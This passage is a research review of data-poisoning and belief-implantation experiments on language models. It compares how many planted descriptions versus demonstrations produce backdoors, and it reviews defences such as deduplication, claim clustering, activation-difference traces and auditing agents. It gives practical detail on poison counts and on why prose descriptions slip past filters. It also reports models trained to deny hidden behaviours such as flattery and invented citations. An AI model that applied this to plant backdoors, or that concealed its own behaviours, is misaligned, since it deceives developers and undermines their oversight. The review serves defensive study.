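Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used only 200 to 500 documents per fact, but for a different purpose. They wanted a single model that would treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Each training document followed a prompt that stated the false fact the document was about. They then tested the model on claims that weren't in any training document.

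The model's performance on these new claims depended on how many other facts it had trained on. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time. It did so 65% of the time after training on documents about 100 facts, and 86% after training on documents about 10,000. As with the celebrity biographies, training on documents about some facts changed how the model handled others. At 200 to 500 documents per fact, the full training set for 10,000 facts would contain 2 to 5 million documents.

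The figure of 200 to 500 is therefore not the number of documents needed to implant one false belief in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger also finetuned 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per fact and without stating the fact in the prompt. These models defended their claims more often when a user pushed back. They also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, a side effect that the model trained on many facts largely avoided.

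### Why the counts do not transfer to pretraining

The experiments differ from pretraining in several ways. Some of the differences make the document counts too low for pretraining, while others may make them too high. If 10,000 documents were enough in pretraining too, someone could implant a false belief by adding about 5 million tokens, or 0.005% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

The most obvious difference is concentration. In Slocum and colleagues' main runs, half of the documents concerned a single claim, and the model trained on eight documents at a time, so it encountered the claim at almost every step. If 10,000 documents were spread evenly through 100 billion tokens, one would appear about every 10 million tokens, and the model might forget part of what it learned from one before it saw the next. It would also be learning many other facts, which greatly reduced how much Allen-Zhu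 and Li's models could store. Kumar and colleagues' result at 1% suggests that dilution is a smaller problem, but 1% is still 200 times the share in this example.

True text on the same subject is another obstacle. A pretraining corpus contains many true statements about baking, and Churina and colleagues' models rarely gave the false answer when only a tenth of the statements were false. Much less text would contradict a claim about an obscure person or a future event. Such a claim's share of the text on its subject may matter more than its share of the whole corpus.

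The small LoRA adapter probably has the opposite effect, since pretraining can change all the weights. Wang and colleagues found that finetuning every weight of Llama 3.3 70B on absurd claims produced stronger belief in them than LoRA training on the same documents. Some of the 2,000 to 10,000 documents may therefore have been needed only because the adapter limited what the model could learn.

Machine-written text does not seem to be a major obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of tokens from real and machine-written documents about recent true events, and the models learned the events about equally well from both.

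Text planted in pretraining also has to keep its effect through everything the developer does afterwards, but these experiments mostly tested the model right after training on the documents. Wang and colleagues finetuned some of their models further on mathematical reasoning, and the implanted beliefs did not weaken, but that training was unrelated to the claims. Post-training that includes correct answers on the same subject would be a harder test.

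## Does poisoning by description need more text or more variety than poisoning by demonstration?

An attacker who wants a model to behave in a certain way could plant documents that describe the behaviour or examples that show it. Going by the chatbot experiments, descriptions should require more text, because a model rarely acts on a description until it has been trained on many wordings of it. A demonstration already has the form of the behaviour, so next-token prediction trains the model to produce it directly.

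Finetuning provides good evidence for the premise about wording, since GPT-3 acted on the chatbot descriptions only when it had read paraphrases. But the paraphrases took up about as much text as the copies that failed. A need for variety means an attacker has to write more distinct documents, but not necessarily more text. Writing them is also easy, as Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents showed. Getting documents into a developer's corpus is probably harder, and there the total matters more than the variety.

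The premise about demonstrations is weaker because it assumes that a planted chat closely resembles the conversations the finished model will have. An outside attacker usually doesn't know how the developer will format those conversations or what later training will contain, so a model may have to generalise from a demonstration too.

To test the whole argument, researchers would have to measure how many tokens of description and how many tokens of demonstration produce the same success rate. Most published comparisons instead train on similar amounts of each and compare the results, which is easier.

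### Equal amounts of planted text

Hu and colleagues made this comparison by pretraining Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, mostly web text. Planted text made up 0.1% of the total and either described or demonstrated a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The researchers then used three stages of post-training on clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes computer commands.

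They tested two versions of the backdoor, which differ in what sets it off. For each combination of model size, version and kind of planted text, they trained three models. Each agent received about 1,000 requests on topics and in styles that did not occur in the planted text, and answered every request 32 times. The attack succeeded on a request if at least one of the 32 answers contained the planted behaviour. These are the average success rates after all the post-training:

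| Parameters | Stronger version, descriptions | Stronger version, demonstrations | Weaker version, descriptions | Weaker version, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Descriptions did better in every row, and the difference grew with model size. Models that had read no planted text never showed the behaviour.

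Counting the best of 32 answers makes a rare behaviour look common. If each answer has a probability p of containing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)³²

This is 3% when p is 0.1%, and 28% when p is 1%. In the largest model with the stronger version, the behaviour appeared in 0.1% of individual answers after demonstrations and 50.9% after descriptions. If p had been 50.9% for every request, the attack would have succeeded on practically all of them. It succeeded on 92.7%, so a few requests must almost never have triggered the behaviour.

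Repeated runs of the same recipe gave very different results. With descriptions and the stronger version, success in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. The advantage of descriptions in the largest model is much too big to come from such variation, because the least successful run with descriptions reached 87.9% and the most successful run with demonstrations only 5.9%.

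The backdoor became much stronger during post-training, although none of the post-training data contained it. With descriptions and the stronger version, average success in the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after finetuning on ordinary conversations and commands, and stayed about the same after the two later stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the low rate after pretraining to the model not yet having learned the agent's chat format. Wu and colleagues similarly found that finetuning a model on questions about some facts made other facts it had memorised usable.

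### Why the demonstrations did so badly

The planted chats used 32 public formats. Hu and colleagues deliberately left out the format in which the finished agent received its requests, since an outside attacker wouldn't know it. This makes the comparison a realistic test of attacks, but it leaves open whether demonstrations are weak in themselves or failed because the format was wrong. Either way, the result counts against the premise that a demonstration already has the form of the behaviour. A planted chat has the form of a particular conversation, and even using 32 formats did not make the behaviour carry over reliably to a new one.

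Hu and colleagues also used more writing styles for the descriptions (50) than for the demonstrations (20). Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents greatly improved a model's ability to apply a claim, so the extra styles may explain some of the descriptions' advantage. They seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 3.2% and 92.7%, but Hu and colleagues never varied only the number of styles. They also planted only diverse documents, so their results don't show whether descriptions would have failed without that diversity.

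Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation. Demonstrations may teach a response pattern that ordinary post-training chats can overwrite, while descriptions may teach a belief that those chats never contradict. Their measurements don't show whether post-training removed the pattern or the model never learned it. After pretraining, the demonstrations had almost no effect in the agent's chat format, but the model couldn't yet use that format properly. A test in one of the 32 planted formats would be more informative.

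Another reason for caution is that the behaviour in every case was to produce essentially the same fixed text, which the descriptions could quote. With the invented chatbots, too, GPT-3 reliably repeated Quokka's fixed phrase but failed to answer in German as Pangolin. Fixed text is therefore probably the easiest case for descriptions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test behaviours that have to adapt to the situation.

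### A study in which examples worked better

A defensive experiment gave the opposite ranking. Developers sometimes have to finetune a model on data that mixes useful and harmful behaviour, and O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to stop the harmful part from spreading. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in one specially marked context but behave well everywhere else. They then taught the model to chat, finetuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice inside the marked context, and tested it without the mark.

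In the main version, the documents contained examples of AI systems misbehaving in the marked context, with commentary that explained the rule. The rate of harmful advice was 21%, compared with 49% in a model that had the same finetuning but no training on such documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the average was 17%, compared with 41%.

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote documents that only described the same kinds of misbehaviour. They compared three models, trained on the examples, the descriptions or an equal mix of both. The examples reduced misbehaviour the most, both on requests for advice and on the broader tests. But the model trained only on descriptions, like the other two, still misbehaved far less than one trained without any of these documents.

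Each model trained on 300 million tokens from its set, but the set of examples contained 261.8 million tokens and the set of descriptions only 140.1 million. Training therefore went through the examples a little more than once on average and the descriptions a little more than twice. The extra exact repetition could have put the descriptions at a disadvantage. The effect was probably small, because there were still about 536,000 different descriptive documents, and Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents 20 times without weakening belief in their more plausible claims.

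The example documents also stated the rule in their commentary, so the experiment compared descriptions with a combination of descriptions and examples. That makes it weak evidence that examples work better on their own. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with the charter, replacing demonstrations with the same amount of description also reduced the effect without removing it. Both results suggest that examples add to the effect of descriptions when a rule has to guide many different responses rather than one fixed text.

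The two studies also had different goals. Hu and colleagues counted how often a planted behaviour appeared, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a behaviour from appearing outside its context. In the defensive study, later finetuning supplied thousands of examples of the harmful behaviour, and the documents only had to change how far it spread. The result therefore doesn't show how much text of either kind is needed to plant a behaviour.

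More text did not always lower the rate of harmful advice. O'Brien and colleagues trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of the example documents. The smallest amount had little effect. Among these models, the rate was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. They suggest that models have trouble learning conditional statements, so very many examples may make the misbehaviour more prominent than the rule that limits it. They did not test this explanation. They also tried only one amount of purely descriptive text, so descriptions might work best at a different amount.

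The same study offers some evidence that examples can need variety too, which weakens the argument that poisoning by description takes more work than poisoning by demonstration. In one set of experiments, the researchers replaced finetuning on risky advice with reinforcement learning that rewarded it. When the documents mixed three kinds of misbehaviour, the misbehaviour stayed within the marked context in every run. When the documents covered only one kind, this failed in at least one run for each kind. The researchers think that the model may need to see several kinds of misbehaviour, or that the mixed documents may have been more diverse overall.

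### Forty thousand documents or three thousand demonstrations

Researchers who have used both methods often choose far more documents than demonstrations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They trained some copies on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown the behaviour. They trained others on 6,000 chats, 3,000 of which demonstrated it, so they used about 13 documents for every demonstration.

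All the resulting models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose the ratio of 13 to 1 without looking for the smallest number of documents or chats that would work. Before measuring how strongly the models showed their behaviour, they also trained every model not to admit to it, and this training included more chats that demonstrated the behaviour. So the models trained on documents had also seen demonstrations by the time they were tested. The researchers say the documents had already been enough to produce the behaviour, but the published scores don't separate the effect of the documents from that of the later chats.

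### How many planted documents are enough?

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of planted text, but only for descriptions. Most of these runs, including all those in the table, used the weaker version of the backdoor. The figure of 500,000 documents is derived from the smaller runs, in which planted documents averaged about 200 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted documents | Poison rate | Success after post-training |
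|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

The lowest poisoning rate for the largest model corresponds to 500,000 tokens of descriptions, and success at that rate was 1.4%. On the same requests, 100 million tokens of demonstrations averaged 0.0%, with at most 0.1% in any run. Descriptions therefore scored higher with a 200th of the text, although 1.4% is only 14 of 1,000 requests and about 0.07% of the individual answers. Each rate had only one run, and the researchers attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. Still, these results don't suggest that descriptions need more text than demonstrations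 for this behaviour.

The first row repeats the most successful of the three main runs, which averaged 10.5%, so the drop at lower rates may be smaller than the table suggests. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also did better with 50,000 planted documents in a smaller corpus than any of the three models of that size did with ten times as many in the full corpus. With differences like these, single runs can't establish a reliable threshold.

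The spacing between planted documents may explain some of the loss at low rates. Each training step in the 100-billion-token runs processed about 786,000 tokens. With 500,000 planted documents, about four appeared in each step on average, but with 2,500, one appeared roughly every 50 steps, which gave the model more time to forget.

Earlier work suggested that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. If the number needed is constant, a larger corpus doesn't protect a model, and the share of poisoned documents an attacker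 needs falls as the corpus grows.

Planting 250 documents is not enough for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted 250 descriptive documents in each of five runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both versions of the backdoor, and the success rate was 0.0% in every run. They describe the behaviours in Souly and colleagues' study as simpler than their own. The harder behaviour might still require a constant number of documents above 250, but these results can neither confirm nor exclude that, because each setting was run only once and model size and corpus size changed together in several of them. Slocum and colleagues needed between 1 million and 5 million tokens to implant a false belief. They varied the number of documents in finetuning, but they also did not test whether the number needed stays constant in a larger corpus.

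### When clean data strengthens the poison

The poison rate can be misleading even in finetuning. Clarke and colleagues told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a certain name. None of the lists contained a German word. A fresh copy finetuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the new copy answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others.

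Longer training doesn't explain this. A model trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture required still gave no German answers. Training on 20 times as many lists from the German-speaking model, without any clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the planted examples, the task of continuing a list always occurs together with the name, so training can link the German trait to either. Linking it to the task is easier. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves only the name to account for the difference. The share of the trait that the model then shows when the name appears is

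L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ is the number of planted examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500.

With these values and identical tasks (q = 1), the formula gives the following results:

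| Planted examples | Clean examples | Poison rate | Share of the trait shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

The last two rows have the same poison rate but very different outcomes, because the number of planted examples sets an upper limit that clean data can't raise. The experiments are roughly consistent with this. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted ones to pick up the trait. But the formula is only a rough guide, since it can't explain why a smaller Gemma model learned the trait from 50,000 planted lists without any clean data.

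The strengthening effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, so the clean data has to resemble the planted data. At very low poison rates, more clean data weakened the trait again once batches averaged less than one planted example. The researchers tested neither pretraining nor planted descriptions, and most of a web corpus does not resemble any particular planted text. On how much text poisoning needs, their results mainly show that a model can learn nothing from a demonstration in the right form until other data makes clear what the behaviour depends on.

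### What a need for variety gives defenders

If an attacker could succeed with copies of one sentence, removing duplicates would be a strong defence. Developers can find exact copies by direct comparison, and near-copies by counting the short word sequences two texts share. "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" contains four three-word sequences, and "The Pangolin chatbot always answers in German" contains five. Two of these appear in both sentences. "Pangolin, a chatbot, gives its replies in German" states the same fact but shares no three-word sequence with either.

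Removing duplicates therefore works best against repeated wording, which is the least useful text for planting a description. It forces an attacker to write restatements, but the attacker would need those anyway for the model to use the description, and a filter that compares wording lets them through.

Restatements all make the same claim, however much else varies. A developer could look for them by turning each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searching for unusually dense groups. The developer could also have a language model list the claims in each document, then count how often each unusual claim appears. The more restatements an attacker needs, the larger the group becomes. Both methods would be less effective against a fact that a model can learn from a few documents. Real news would also form similar groups, since many articles may report the same new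 product within days.

False alarms would be common, but they would not necessarily do much harm. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary text, and planted text makes up 0.0005% of the corpus. Even if the filter finds every planted document, it flags 200 times as much ordinary text as planted text. People could not check all the flagged text by hand, but a developer could discard it and lose only about a thousandth of the corpus.

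Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch almost every planted document, partly because Souly and colleagues found that a small number can be enough to poison a model. Their own results are slightly more encouraging. A filter that caught 90% of 500,000 planted documents would leave 50,000, and the success rate in the largest model was 0.8% with 50,000 documents, compared with 20.0% with 500,000. But the rate in the 1.7-billion-parameter model was still 20.8% with 50,000, so a partial filter may help a lot in one training run and hardly at all in another.

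Demonstrations written as chat transcripts have formatting markers that stand out in a web corpus, so developers can search for them. Hu and colleagues point out that descriptions in ordinary prose have no such markers, which makes them harder to filter. For the behaviour they studied, descriptions also worked better than demonstrations.

Developers can also examine the model after training. Ordinary tests of ability are no help, because the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining and the clean model 58.3%. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked inside the network instead. They ran a model before and after finetuning on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the change in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

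δ̄ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then translated this average into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it generated text, like the steering vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues used. The resulting text resembled the finetuning data. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the finetuning's general purpose as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

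The study's 33 models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents. In a small Gemma model trained on false claims about baking, the average change pointed to words such as "Culinary". The agent concluded that the finetuning data gave technical instructions for cooking, and this answer scored three out of five. So a trace can reveal the subject of planted text without revealing which claims are false.

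Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to documents that all share one idea. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also made the model learn the intended content less well. This suggests that poison would be harder to detect in pretraining, where even at a rate of 0.1% there are 999 tokens of other text for every planted one. The method also needs a version of the model from before it was trained on the planted text, and no useful one exists if that text is spread throughout pretraining.

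Questioning the model may work better against descriptions than against demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator search for hidden behaviours in their models, using several sets of tools. Models trained on documents admitted to their behaviours more readily than those trained on demonstrations, even after training against admitting them. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against admission. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger kind.

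One of the most effective tools had the model continue plain text without any chat format. When another model supplied varied openings, the investigator found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest group, and in 82.6% on document-trained models given the stronger training against admitting the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that plain text matches the format of the training documents. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of a behaviour can apparently still write another, even after being trained not to mention the behaviour in conversation. They trained their models on concentrated sets of documents about a single behaviour, so the success rates could be much lower for descriptions scattered through a pretraining corpus.
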